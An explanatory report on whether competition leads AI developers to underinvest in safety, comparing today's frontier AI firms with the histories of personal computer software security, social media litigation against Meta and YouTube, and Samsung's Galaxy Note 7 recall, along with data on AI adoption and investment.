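# Perverse incentives in AI development, compared with the computer, the internet and the mobile phone

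## What are perverse incentives and general-purpose technologies?

A perverse incentive is a reward that leads people to act against its purpose, or against what they collectively want. Economists apply the term to bounties, subsidies, bonus schemes and entire markets. The term is relevant to artificial intelligence (AI) because some companies building the most capable systems regard them as both valuable and dangerous, yet still compete to build them. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, told prospective shareholders in 2026 that AI is "one of the most consequential technologies in human history", and said its purpose was to secure the benefits and mitigate the risks. Its founders had left OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, because they were concerned that it was not on a path to develop AI safely. According to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO*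 (2026), the two companies have been close competitors since Anthropic launched Claude in early 2023, a few months after ChatGPT appeared.

### Bad rewards, contests and costs to outsiders

The usual example of a perverse incentive is a story from British India. The colonial government wanted fewer live venomous cobras in Delhi, so it paid a bounty for dead ones, which are easier to count. Hunters killed many snakes, but then people began to breed cobras for the income. When officials found out and ended the scheme, the breeders released their snakes, leaving the city with more cobras than before. The story may not be true, but the economist Horst Siebert took the name "cobra effect" from it in 2001.

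Organisations make the same mistake with their own staff. A company that wants loyal customers may pay its sales team for each contract signed, and get contracts that customers soon cancel. Such cases are examples of Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart: a measure stops being a good measure once people treat it as a target. In these cases, whoever set the reward can at least change it.

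Competition can also create a perverse incentive, even when nobody chose a bad reward. Suppose two fishing crews share a lake, and each can either rest its nets in the spawning season or keep fishing. If both rest, each earns 10 a year. If both fish, the stock shrinks and each earns 6. If only one fishes, it earns 12 and the other earns 4. Each crew does better by fishing whatever the other does (12 against 10, or 6 against 4), so both fish and earn 6 instead of 10. This is a collective-action problem, in which each party's best choice leaves all of them worse off than a joint choice would. Neither crew can solve it alone. They need an agreement that each can trust the other to keep, or a rule that binds both. Formal models of an AI race put developers in the place of the crews.

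The crews suffer from the overfishing they cause, but in many markets the loss falls on other people. An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people outside a transaction and so plays no part in the decision. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) uses road vehicles as an example. A safety failure can injure the people in the vehicle, as well as pedestrians and other drivers, who bought nothing from the manufacturer. Market forces give the manufacturer a reason to protect its customers if they can find out how safe the product is. The manufacturer has much less market incentive to protect bystanders, because their safety brings in no matching revenue.

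For example, a test might cost a manufacturer $10 million and lower the expected harm from its product by $50 million, of which $5 million would have fallen on the manufacturer through lawsuits and lost customers. Society as a whole gains $40 million from the test, but the manufacturer loses $5 million and will skip it if it looks only at its own accounts. Product liability law and safety regulation exist partly to close this gap between the manufacturer's interest and society's, by moving some of the outsiders' loss back onto the company.

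### General-purpose technologies

A general-purpose technology is one that people use across the economy, that keeps improving and that makes further inventions possible. The definition comes from the economists Bresnahan and Trajtenberg (1995), who argued in *General Purpose Technologies "Engines of Growth?"* that a few such technologies seem to drive whole eras of growth. They named three marks:

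- **Pervasiveness:** many other industries use the technology as an input.
- **Potential for improvement:** the technology itself has room to become much better over time.
- **Innovational complementarities:** when the technology improves, research and development in the industries that use it becomes more productive.

Their historical candidates were the steam engine and the electric motor, and their modern ones were semiconductors and computers. The computer clearly qualifies, because banks, hospitals and factories all run on computers, the cost of a calculation has fallen for decades, and inventions from computer-aided design to genome sequencing depend on cheap calculation. The internet qualifies for the same reasons. Nearly every sector uses it, its capacity has grown enormously since dial-up, and it made online retail and cloud computing possible. Some economists group the two together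 as information technology and treat it as a single general-purpose technology, comparable with electricity.

The mobile phone is harder to classify. It has spread at least as widely as the personal computer. But a smartphone is a small computer that reaches the internet by radio, and people could already do much of what they do with it at a desk, though less conveniently. It can therefore be seen as an application of the computer and the internet. The opposing argument is that ride-hailing and mobile payments needed people to carry a connected device, which would give the phone complementary inventions of its own. The three marks have no numerical threshold, so the classification is a matter of judgement.

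These marks matter for incentives because a widely used technology has widespread side effects. Customers pay the seller, but much of the benefit and harm reaches people who never dealt with the seller. Not all of these externalities are reasons for caution. If a technology helps other industries invent medicines, delaying it also harms patients who have no dealings with the developer.

### Who the developers are and who pays for them

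A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. In late 2026 the American ones depend on different sources of money. Google and Meta build their models inside large listed companies and can pay for them from advertising and other established businesses. SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, listed its shares in June 2026 and owns the developer xAI, which it acquired earlier in the year. Its AI division brought in $7.56 billion of the group's $14.58 billion revenue in the third quarter, much of it from renting computing capacity to other developers, according to Financial Express' *SpaceX's AI boom pays off* (2026). Anthropic was private until 19 November 2026, when its shares began trading on the Nasdaq. Anthropic (2026) put the offering at 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, about $93.5 billion, and further shares went to companies including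 Google, Microsoft and Nvidia in private placements. WGCU reported a resulting valuation of around $1.5 trillion. OpenAI is still private. It reportedly raised $15 billion in November, half the sum it had first sought, at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Reportedly Raises $15B At $1.25 Trillion Valuation* names the Japanese investor SoftBank and the chipmaker Nvidia as large earlier backers. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, expects the company to be ready for a listing in 2027, according to TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027* (2026).

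China's developers have the same mix of ownership. DeepSeek and Moonshot AI are private and preparing to sell shares, while Z.AI and MiniMax listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, according to The Straits Times' *China's next AI deals clouded by sell-off after Anthropic IPO* (2026). Alibaba and Xiaomi develop models inside larger listed companies. Whether all of these developers count as near the frontier depends on how broadly "near" is defined. Mint's *China AI Model Stocks' $150 Billion Drop Shows No Sign of Easing* placed the newest Z.AI and MiniMax models far behind those of the American leaders on a widely used index, and slightly behind DeepSeek's, Alibaba's and Xiaomi's.

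Several of these competitors are also one another's suppliers and part-owners. Anthropic rents computing capacity from SpaceX. Google's parent company, Alphabet, holds nearly 10% of Anthropic and Amazon close to 11%, both in non-voting shares, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO Listing LIVE Updates* (2026). When Claude does well, Google loses customers but gains as an investor, so its position is more complicated than that of a fishing crew on a shared lake. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a US company form in which directors must balance shareholders' returns with a stated public purpose and the interests of those the company affects.

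### What counts as safety spending

Safety spending is the time, computing power, staff and sales that a developer gives up to reduce the harm its systems may do. The most visible part is the time spent on testing before a release, when evaluators check whether a model can, for example, help someone make a biological weapon. Each additional week of testing is a week without income from the new model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that a developer that delays a release for more testing risks losing market share to less cautious competitors.

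Some safety measures continue to cost money after release because they use computing power. Many developers run content filters, which screen what users type and what the model produces. Bengio and colleagues rate these filters as very effective against accidental harm and misuse, but the filters need extra computation, on chips that could otherwise serve more customers or train the next model. Safety work also takes staff time, since an engineer who spends a month trying to break a model's safeguards is not spending that month on a product.

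The largest sacrifice may be withholding a product from sale. Many developers have published safety frameworks, which specify the safeguards that a model's capabilities require before training or release can continue. Bengio and colleagues list the rules of a dozen companies as they stood at the time of writing. Meta's framework ruled out releasing a model in its "high" risk tier and required development to stop in its "critical" tier. OpenAI's framework required development to halt at its own critical level until the safeguards met a specified standard. A company that keeps such a rule gives up all the revenue the model would have earned during the wait.

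A company's accounts record spending on salaries and chips, but not the revenue lost by delaying a release, which outsiders cannot easily estimate. Some spending is also hard to classify. Training a model to follow its instructions reliably makes it both safer and easier to sell, so an accountant could record the cost under safety or product development. A developer's own total for safety would therefore be hard to compare with a rival's. The first *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio et al., 2025) acknowledged that direct studies of safety investment in the AI market were lacking.

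### The claim about AI developers

Critics claim that competition, growth targets and shareholders' expectations lead these companies to spend less on safety than they would choose if they could all commit to an amount together, and less than would be best for everyone the technology affects. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) uses much the same comparison in a mathematical model, setting the market's level of investment against the best levels for the industry's profits and for welfare.

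Even without rivals, a developer can provide less safety than society would prefer, because outsiders bear part of the harm. For developers to provide less than they would choose together, there must be another cause, such as a contest that penalizes any developer that slows down alone. Rewards inside a company can add to either shortfall. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), a paper on compulsory insurance for frontier AI companies, argues that managers probably put short-term revenue growth ahead of long-term safety, and that start-ups feel pressure to survive on top of the race for market dominance. This is a tentative inference from how such firms work.

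The claim can be true even if developers spend a lot on safety and the people who run them are careful. A company could spend billions and still spend too little if the possible harm were large enough. The claim also doesn't imply that more is always better, since past some point another month of testing prevents too little harm to be worthwhile. Whether spending falls short therefore depends largely on how dangerous the technology is. Somebody who thinks a catastrophe very unlikely will put society's preferred amount far lower than somebody who thinks it a serious possibility, so the two may disagree about whether the same budget is enough. Comparing spending with what developers themselves want avoids part of this dispute, because it takes the developers' own estimate of the danger as given.

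The *International AI Safety Report 2026* comes closest to an official statement of the argument. Governments that attended the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England mandated the series, and nominees of more than 30 countries and international organisations advised the writers. The report does not necessarily represent those governments' views, and it recommends no policies. Bengio and colleagues list market failure among the obstacles to managing AI risks. They argue that private companies have less reason to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace, and that many potential harms from AI fall on third parties. Their example is a system that lets users create sexual images of real people without consent. The people in the images suffer psychological and social harm that is not included in the cost of developing the system.

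Bengio and colleagues argue that competition makes the problem worse, because firms that invest heavily in reducing risk may fall behind firms that put speed first. Similarly, a government that regards AI as a strategic asset may hesitate to impose safety measures if it believes that other governments will not. Liability law could in principle make companies pay for the harm they cause, but Bengio and colleagues consider it uncertain whether existing law can do so. Victims may find it hard to trace a harm to a particular design decision, and responsibility is spread over the model's developer, the application's builder, the business that deploys it and the user.

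The 2025 edition adds that markets with high fixed costs, low costs for each additional customer and network effects (a product gains value as more people use it) tend to create competitive pressure that discourages investment in safety. The market for general-purpose AI has these features. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars before the first sale, so a developer has good reason to win customers early. The evidence for the link to safety came from economic theory and studies of other fields. The edition also notes that a developer that releases a risky model may lose its reputation and its users' trust, which in the long term could give it a stronger reason to invest in safety than short-term competition suggests.

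## How did competition treat safety when computers, the internet and mobile phones were new?

The *International AI Safety Report* links weak investment in safety to high fixed costs, cheap additional copies and network effects. The personal computer market of the 1990s had all three. Software companies hurried to establish their products and dealt with security afterwards. Companies competed in similar ways over the internet and the mobile phone, but the harms and the time it took to correct them were different. The cases below are well-known failures. They cannot show how often competition damages safety, because faults that a company fixes before release rarely make the news.

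### Personal computers: ship first, patch later

The Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson argued in *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001) that computers are insecure at least as much because of perverse incentives as because of technical difficulty. His first example was fraud at cash machines. When an American customer disputed a withdrawal, the bank had to prove that the customer was mistaken or lying. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Banks there became careless, and waves of fraud eventually forced them to act. American banks spent less on security and suffered much less fraud. Anderson concluded that trouble is likely when the party able to protect a system is not the one that suffers if it fails.

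Anderson then explained why software companies had little reason to protect their customers. Besides network effects and the low cost of copying software, he pointed to the cost of switching, since customers who have built their work around a program find it expensive to leave. In theory, a seller's customer base is worth the total its customers would have to spend to switch. If a million businesses would each need $2,000 to move to a rival, the customer base is worth about $2 billion. Markets like this tend to end up with one dominant firm, so a company that spends a year on security can lose the whole market. Anderson quoted the so-called Microsoft philosophy, "we'll ship it on Tuesday and get it right by version 3". Cynics blamed it on the character of Microsoft's founder, Bill Gates, but Anderson called it perfectly rational in many such markets.

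The seller of an operating system also has to attract other companies to write programs for it. Compulsory security makes their work harder, so a seller that insists on it risks losing them to a rival platform. Anderson used this to explain why Windows 95 and 98 shipped with little or no security support, and why programmers could easily bypass the access controls in Windows NT, Microsoft's system for businesses.

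Customers might have rewarded a safer product if they could have recognised one. Anderson illustrated the problem with an example from the economist George Akerlof. Suppose a used-car market has 100 good cars worth $3,000 each and 100 bad ones worth $1,000 each, and only the sellers know which is which. Buyers will offer about $2,000, the average. Owners of good cars refuse to sell at that price, and once buyers notice that only bad cars are left, the price falls to $1,000. Similarly, a company that spends more on security can't charge for it if customers can't tell that its product is more secure.

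Independent testing could in principle solve this problem, but under the Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying product security, the seller chose and paid the evaluator. Sellers therefore had a reason to look for the laboratory that would ask the fewest questions. Anderson had worked on about half a dozen disputed cases and found the scheme unsatisfactory in all of them.

Some of the harm was an externality, meaning that it fell on people who had not bought the software. In early 2000, attackers took over many poorly protected computers and used them to flood well-known websites with traffic. The economist Hal Varian, whom Anderson cited, observed that a computer owner might pay $100 to protect their own machine but would hardly pay $1 to stop it being used against Amazon.

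Patching a product after release does not fully make up for shipping it early, because a defender has to find nearly every serious bug and an attacker needs only one. Anderson imagined a program with a million bugs, each of which would take a billion hours of testing to find on average. An attacker with 1,000 hours a year finds about one bug. A defender with 10 million hours finds about 10,000, which is 1% of the total, so the defender has probably missed the attacker's bug. (Anderson put the defender's share at 10%, but his assumptions give 1%.)

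Anderson argues from theory and examples, and he acknowledged that economists dispute parts of the theory of network effects. His paper doesn't establish that early release was bad on balance. People got useful, affordable computers sooner, and a security flaw mattered less on a home computer that was rarely online. The flaws became more damaging as more machines were connected.

### Microsoft's change of course

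On 15 January 2002 Gates told all full-time staff that "Trustworthy Computing", which covered security, privacy and availability, was now Microsoft's highest priority. When adding features conflicted with fixing security problems, he wrote, "we need to choose security." The Register's *MS' highest priority must be security* (2002) printed the full memo with a sceptical introduction. Gates had cited changes to the email program Outlook as a good example, but the article said Microsoft had made these simple changes only after years of public humiliation.

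Accounts of what prompted the memo differ. Microsoft's *The Ten Year Milestone of Trustworthy Computing and Privacy* (2012) attributes it to a series of attacks, including "I Love You", Code Red and Nimda, malicious programs that had spread among Windows computers in 2000 and 2001. But a spokesman quoted at the time in Reuters' *Gates Calls For New Focus On Security* (2002) said the memo was not a response to any particular incident. Michael Howard, a Microsoft security specialist, recalls in Microsoft (2022) that he explained software vulnerabilities to Gates at a two-hour meeting in December 2001, and that the executive Craig Mundie then proposed the programme's themes.

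Gates mentioned the September 11 attacks and the previous year's viruses, but he also gave a commercial reason. Microsoft was about to launch .NET, a platform for services delivered over the internet, and he warned that people would not use it unless they trusted it. Fisher (2002), in *Gates*, similarly described the campaign as an effort to repair the company's reputation before the launch. These explanations are compatible, because the viruses had damaged Microsoft's reputation just when a new product depended on it. Microsoft had also already won the market for desktop operating systems, so delaying a product for security work no longer carried the risk it had in 1995.

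Microsoft's new security policy took time away from development. USENIX's *Bill Gates M/S (1/15/2002)*, a conference slide that cites The New York Times, says that 7,000 programmers would stop development in February 2002 for security training. In *Gates Puts Focus on Trustworthy Computing*, Cherry (2002) called the policy the company's third security initiative in a year, but thought it was more likely to succeed than the others because it came from the top of the company.

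Products already in use remained vulnerable. The Slammer and Blaster worms spread around the world in 2003 through flaws Microsoft had already patched, because many customers had not installed the patches. In 2004 Microsoft made its Security Development Lifecycle, a set of security checks at each stage of writing software, mandatory for most of its products. It also released a Windows XP update that turned on the built-in firewall by default. This was nine years after Windows 95, and by then users, their employers and the owners of attacked websites had paid for most of the damage.

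### The internet: growth as the measure of success

Facebook, Instagram and YouTube charge most users nothing and sell their attention to advertisers. Their income therefore depends on how many people visit, how often they return and how long they stay, which a company can measure every day. An engineer can send a new kind of notification to a small share of users, compare their visits with everyone else's and keep the change if visits rise. If some 14-year-olds also lose an hour of sleep because of the notification, those figures don't include the loss. Network effects add to the pressure to increase use, because people tend to join the service their friends already use.

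In 2016 Andrew Bosworth, a Facebook vice-president, defended the pursuit of growth in an internal memo called "The Ugly". He argued that connecting people was so valuable that "all the work we do in growth is justified". *Read the Controversial 2016 Facebook Memo* (Bronner) reported that Bosworth accepted this might lead to a death through bullying or help terrorists coordinate an attack. VentureBeat (2018) noted that he considered the company's growth tactics more important to its success than products such as News Feed. When BuzzFeed News published the memo in 2018, Bosworth said that he did not agree with it and had written it to provoke debate. The memo is therefore poor evidence of official policy, but it shows that a senior executive described the trade-off between growth and safety to his colleagues years before the courts examined it.

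Lawsuits later revealed company documents about children. According to The Free Press Journal's *Meta & YouTube Found Guilty In Landmark Social Media Addiction Trial* (2026), lawyers showed a Los Angeles jury an internal document from Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, that reportedly said, "If we wanna win big with teens, we must bring them in as tweens." According to a second document, 11-year-olds were four times as likely to return to Instagram as to rival apps, although the minimum age was 13. The plaintiff's lawyers chose these documents to support their case. The documents are evidence of what Meta wanted and measured, but they do not by themselves prove that the apps made children ill.

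On 25 March 2026, a jury found that Meta and YouTube had substantially harmed a 20-year-old woman known as KGM, who had started using YouTube at six and Instagram at nine. It found that the companies had designed their platforms negligently, knew the design was dangerous and failed to warn users (Duffy, *Meta and YouTube found liable in social media addiction trial*, 2026). KGM's lawyers had focused on the apps' design instead of their content (KIOS, *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial*, 2026). The jury awarded her $6 million and assigned 70% of it to Meta. Both companies rejected the verdict. Meta said that teenagers' mental health "cannot be linked to a single app", and it had appealed by July (ABC News, *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame*, 2026).

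A day earlier, a jury in New Mexico had ordered Meta to pay $375 million for misrepresenting how safe its platforms were for young people. In August, in the second phase of the case, Judge Bryan Biedscheid found that Meta had created a public nuisance. He ordered it to pay another $567 million and change how its platforms treat children in the state. He compared the harm to factory pollution, which spreads beyond the factory and burdens everyone, according to Reuters' *Meta ordered to pay $567M in New Mexico*. Meta said it would appeal.

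In the largest case about young users, which ended without a finding, a coalition of states alleged that Meta had built features that drove compulsive use by children and had misled the public about the risks. The trial began on 18 August and the parties announced a settlement eight days later, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026). Scientific American reported that Meta denied all wrongdoing but accepted a default limit of two hours a day for users under 18, a block from midnight to 6 am and an independent auditor. A federal judge has since approved the deal, according to News Anyway's *Meta Teen Social Media Settlement Brings Platform Overhaul and $17bn Penalty* (2026), which puts the maximum payment at $17.1 billion and says the widely reported figure of $18 billion apparently includes a separate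 settlement with Texas.

Lawsuits by individuals and school districts continue. In late October Meta settled with two more teenagers shortly before their case was due to be heard, according to The Korea Times' *Meta settles with teen in social media depression trial* (2026).

The biggest penalty concerned privacy. The state of New Mexico sued Meta after the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica obtained the data of up to 87 million Facebook users. In September a second New Mexico jury found that Meta had misled users about how it handled their personal data, among other things. On 21 October Judge Francis Mathew ordered Meta to pay $25 billion and wrote that the deception was intentional (Schuettler, 2026, *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion for deceiving users*). State law would have supported a penalty of more than $219 billion (*Meta ordered to pay $25bn to New Mexico*, 2026).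 Meta said it was confident of winning on appeal.

Whether these sums would deter a company depends on how much it earned from the conduct, which outsiders don't know. Meta made about $60 billion in profit in 2025, according to Boise State Public Radio's *Court orders Instagram and Facebook's Meta to pay $567M* (2026), so the two payments in New Mexico's child-safety case equal less than six days' profit. Spread over ten years, the multistate settlement would average at most $1.7 billion a year. That is under 1% of Meta's 2025 revenue, which was $201 billion according to Canadian Lawyer's *Meta settles teen social media addiction suit with US states*. The much larger privacy penalty would take more than 40% of a year's profit if it survived the appeal.

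The settlement also treats teenage safety as a collective-action problem. Meta (2026) argued that teenagers who face restrictions on one app move to another, and urged TikTok and YouTube to adopt the same standard. If competitors agree to similar terms, Meta's daily limit falls to one hour and the night-time block runs from 10 pm to 7 am. About $5 billion of the payment also depends on rivals adopting similar measures and the larger platforms making comparable payments, according to The Star's *Factbox-What Meta agreed to in US teen safety settlement* (2026). Meta has a commercial interest in seeing its competitors restricted too, but Biedscheid raised a similar concern, declining to order age verification partly because imposing it on Meta and not on other social media companies would be "inequitable and unduly injurious".

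### Mobile phones: the Galaxy Note 7

Samsung began selling the Galaxy Note 7, a large smartphone, on 19 August 2016, about four weeks before Apple's iPhone 7 went on sale. That September, people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that Samsung's managers had brought the launch forward because they expected the new iPhone to be unexciting, and had pressed suppliers to meet tighter deadlines. Samsung replied that it released products only when they were ready.

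Within days, owners were posting pictures of burnt phones. On 2 September, after confirming 35 cases worldwide, Samsung stopped sales and offered to replace all 2.5 million phones it had shipped. The replacements used batteries from a different supplier, but some of those phones overheated too. In early October, one began smoking on a passenger plane in Kentucky before take-off, and the crew evacuated the aircraft. Samsung ended production for good on 11 October, less than eight weeks after sales began, and American authorities banned the phone from all flights that week.

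Samsung published its explanation in January 2017, after engineers had tested more than 200,000 phones and 30,000 batteries. In one supplier's batteries, the casing left too little room and bent the electrodes at a corner. In the other's, welding had left sharp points of metal that could pierce the layer separating the electrodes. Either fault could cause a short circuit and a fire. The investigation did not establish that the early launch caused these faults, so the link to competition with Apple remains plausible but unproven. The Wall Street Journal had also reported that Samsung, unlike other large phone makers, certified its batteries in its own laboratory. This tied the evaluator to the seller even more closely than the arrangement Anderson criticised.

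Some owners suffered burns and property damage, but Samsung bore most of the financial cost. It estimated that it lost more than $5 billion in operating profit, roughly a fifth of what it earned that year. About 3 million phones had been sold, so the loss was around $1,700 per phone, about twice the retail price.

### Why the delays differed

The Note 7's fault was easy to notice and trace, because a phone fire does damage within minutes and each phone has one manufacturer and a serial number. Rival phones caught fire far less often, so nobody could plausibly blame smartphones in general. Regulators already had the power to order recalls, and owners who had lost confidence could buy another brand, often one that ran the same Android apps.

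None of this applied to social media. Depression develops over months or years and has many causes, and a teenager may use several apps at once. In 2023 a committee of the US National Academies reviewed the research and concluded that it did not support the claim that social media changes adolescents' health across the population. A jury can decide that an app harmed one woman without settling that wider question. Advertisers paid the companies, so a distressed teenager who kept scrolling still brought in revenue. KGM's verdict came about a decade after she joined Instagram, and the states' settlement came nearly three years after they sued.

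The mobile phone shows that competition's effect on safety depends heavily on who is hurt. Texting drivers kill other road users, who have no part in the sale of the phone. Apple applied for a patent on a way to lock a driver's phone in 2008, but did not add a setting that silences notifications while driving until 2017. In 2018 a California appeals court rejected a suit by parents who said that a driver using Apple's video-calling app had killed their daughter. The court held that Apple owed the family no duty of care. The danger was at least as serious as a burning battery, but neither customers nor the courts gave Apple much reason to act quickly.

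In all three industries, companies fixed safety problems only after people had been harmed, and they acted fastest where the harm was visible and fell on the buyer. Even then, companies may act slowly if customers can't easily leave. Windows buyers lost files and working days to viruses, but most had too much invested in Windows programs to switch, and more than six years passed between Windows 95 and Gates's memo. Samsung's customers could easily switch to another phone, and Samsung recalled the Note 7 after two weeks.

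## Is AI more powerful than those technologies, and does that change the incentives?

Companies corrected the earlier technologies after they had done some damage, and society could absorb that damage. Correcting AI late could fail if AI spreads faster, costs more to build or can do much greater damage. "More powerful" can mean any of these, and each affects incentives differently. For example, fast adoption raises the reward for releasing early, but a company can't repair a mistake afterwards if the harm is irreversible.

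### Two views of AI's importance

Anthropic told investors in its prospectus that AI would transform every sector of the world economy in ways "greater than the impact of industrialization, electricity, semiconductors, and the internet", according to Bryce's *Anthropic’s $1.5 Trillion IPO Is Coming. Where’s The Juice?* The company added that AI could speed up global growth and greatly improve people's lives if it fulfils its potential and the risks are well managed. It also expects economic disruption like that of earlier technologies "but greater in magnitude", according to *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* in the Hindustan Times. A critic in The Nation's *The Gospel According to Anthropic* asked whether AI was supposed to exceed each of the four or all of them together.

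The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor take the opposing view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They count electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies, and they expect AI to transform the economy over decades. They distinguish between inventing a new AI method, building a product with it and changing how an organisation works to make use of that product. Invention may be quick, but organisations change slowly, especially where mistakes are dangerous.

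Narayanan and Kapoor think this leaves time for ordinary safety practice, such as audits, monitoring, limits on what a system can access and backups that take over when it fails. They argue that a system would have to do minor jobs well before anyone trusted it with important ones, so people would probably find its worst faults early.

If Anthropic is right about AI's economic impact, the leading developers are competing for an enormous prize. Anthropic cited an estimate by the research firm IDC that the impact would total $22.5 trillion through 2031, and said the figure was probably too low, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*. A developer that captured 2% of that sum would take in $450 billion. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that the change will take decades, a lead of a few months matters much less. But developers act on what their managers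 and investors believe, so belief in a huge prize can encourage haste even if it is wrong.

### Faster adoption, but shallow use

In surveys of Americans aged 18 to 64, the share who use generative AI, which produces text, images or code, rose from 44.6% in the third quarter of 2024 to 61.8% in the second quarter of 2026 (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2026, *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall*).

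To compare AI with older technologies, the economists counted the years from each one's first mass-market product: the IBM PC in August 1981, the opening of the internet to commercial traffic in April 1995 and ChatGPT in November 2022. According to the St. Louis Fed's *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (2024), the personal computer had reached only 20% of people after three years, and the internet about 20% after two. After 20 years, the figures were 66% for the personal computer and 75% for the internet. AI came close to the personal computer's 20-year share in three and a half years.

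The difference in adoption is smaller at work. *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2024) reports that 25% of American workers used a computer at work in 1984, three years after the IBM PC appeared. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Equitable Growth, 2026) reports that 33% of workers used AI in August 2024 and 45% in May 2026.

AI was also easier to adopt. Bick and colleagues point out that early computer users had to buy expensive hardware, and internet users needed a modem and a contract with a provider. People can use ChatGPT for free on a device they already own, so AI has spread quickly partly because the earlier technologies succeeded.

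There is less evidence on mobile phones. According to Forrester's *The State Of GenAI And Consumers For 2026*, 68% of American consumers used a smartphone as their main mobile phone eight years after the first iPhone, while 38% of online adults had used generative AI three years after ChatGPT's release. The AI figure is well below the 56% that Bick and colleagues found in late 2025, which suggests that estimates depend heavily on whom a survey asks and how.

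AI is widely used, but people haven't necessarily handed over much of their work to it. In *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) describe adoption as "widespread but shallow". They asked workers which of their occupation's main tasks they used AI for. In four out of five occupations, more than 20% of workers used it, but no single task had an adoption rate above 70%.

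Only about a quarter of users say they use AI every day, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* (2026), which also notes that survey results conflict on whether use at work is still rising. Companies have adopted AI more slowly than their employees. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that about 18% of American firms had adopted AI by the end of 2025, while about 41% of workers reported using generative AI for their jobs that November.

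These findings fit Narayanan and Kapoor's account, particularly where errors have serious consequences. Researchers had predicted from the nature of the work that 61% of medical secretaries and administrative assistants would use AI, but only 16.8% did. Equitable Growth also found less use than predicted for prescribing treatments, and links such shortfalls to privacy rules and the consequences of errors. Use could still deepen, because workers who have used AI for at least six months apply it to more of their tasks.

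Cheap and rapid adoption makes an early release more attractive to developers. A company can offer a new model to its existing customers on the day of release, without building a factory or shipping stock. A dangerous fault can therefore reach millions of people before anyone outside the company has examined it.

### Why productivity gains take decades

The economic historian Paul David explained in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990) why an important technology may have little measurable effect for decades. Companies had been buying computers for years, yet productivity was growing slowly. David noted that electricity had followed the same course. Power stations opened in London and New York in the early 1880s, but in 1899 electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories, and it took roughly two more decades for them to supply half.

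The delay came from the design of the factories. A steam-powered factory had one large engine, which turned long overhead shafts connected to each machine by belts. The first owners to electrify often replaced the engine with a big electric motor and kept the shafts, which gained them little. The larger savings came from giving each machine its own motor. Owners could then build lighter, single-storey factories, arrange the machines in the order of the work and stop one without stopping the others. But this often required a new factory, and few owners wanted to scrap one that still worked. Manufacturing productivity didn't surge until the 1920s, and David estimated that the spread of electric motors could account for about half of the acceleration.

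Computers followed a similar path. American labour productivity grew by about 1.5% a year from the early 1970s to 1995 and then by nearly 3% a year for about a decade. This faster growth began about 14 years after the IBM PC went on sale.

AI's estimated effect on productivity has been modest so far. In late 2024, workers who used AI told Bick and colleagues that it saved them 5.4% of their working time, or about two hours in a 40-hour week. Averaged over all workers, including those who didn't use AI, the saving was 1.4%. The economists calculated that this could produce a one-time productivity increase of 1.1%. That estimate depends on workers' own guesses and on whether they use the saved time productively.

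Small gains at this stage don't settle the dispute over AI's importance. The Federal Reserve (2026) describes high investment before measurable productivity gains as characteristic of general-purpose technologies, but a technology that later fell short of investors' expectations would look much the same early on.

The delay matters for safety because it means longer testing could hurt a developer much more than it hurts society. If companies need 20 years to reorganise their work around AI, three more months of testing would postpone only a small part of the eventual benefit. But in those three months, the developer's customers might choose a rival and build their work around its products.

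### More capital than the telecommunications boom

A software company in the 1990s could enter a market with some programmers and office space, but AI developers need data centres. This makes them more like the telecommunications companies of the late 1990s, which laid fibre-optic cable for the traffic they expected the internet to bring. American telecommunications companies raised their annual capital spending from $47 billion in 1995 to $121 billion in 2000.

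Estimates of AI investment vary because analysts count different things. Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, counts capital spending by the largest cloud-computing companies (Asianet Newsable, *Apollo's Torsten Slok Says AI Capex Is Growing Nearly Twice As Fast*). The research firm TS Lombard estimates American spending on AI and data centres (Forbes Croatia, *Ulaganja SAD-a u umjetnu inteligenciju dosegnut će 2% BDP-a*). Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh of Columbia Business School includes power supply and looks ahead to 2032 (EconoTimes, *AI Infrastructure Scenario Would Top Past U.S. Investment Booms by GDP Share*, 2026).

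| Estimate | AI investment as a share of US GDP | Telecommunications boom |
|---|---|---|
| Slok, in Asianet Newsable | 1.4% in 2025; forecast of about 3% a year in 2027–2029 | Rose by 0.4 percentage points, against a forecast 2.5 for AI from 2023 to 2027 |
| TS Lombard, in Forbes Croatia | About 2% in 2026 | 1–2% at its peak around 2000 |
| Van Nieuwerburgh, in EconoTimes | Average of 3.63% in a scenario for 2025–2032 | Average of 1.10% in 1996–2003 |

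Van Nieuwerburgh has said that his historical figures use different bases, so the comparison is rough. *The AI boom has doubled computing infrastructure's share of US GDP* (Juniewicz, 2026) counts only investment in AI data centres, hardware and networking, and gives a lower figure of about 0.8% of GDP for the first quarter of 2026. On that measure, AI had not clearly overtaken the telecommunications boom. The broader estimates put AI spending in 2026 near or above the top of the range for the telecommunications peak, and most forecasters expect it to keep rising.

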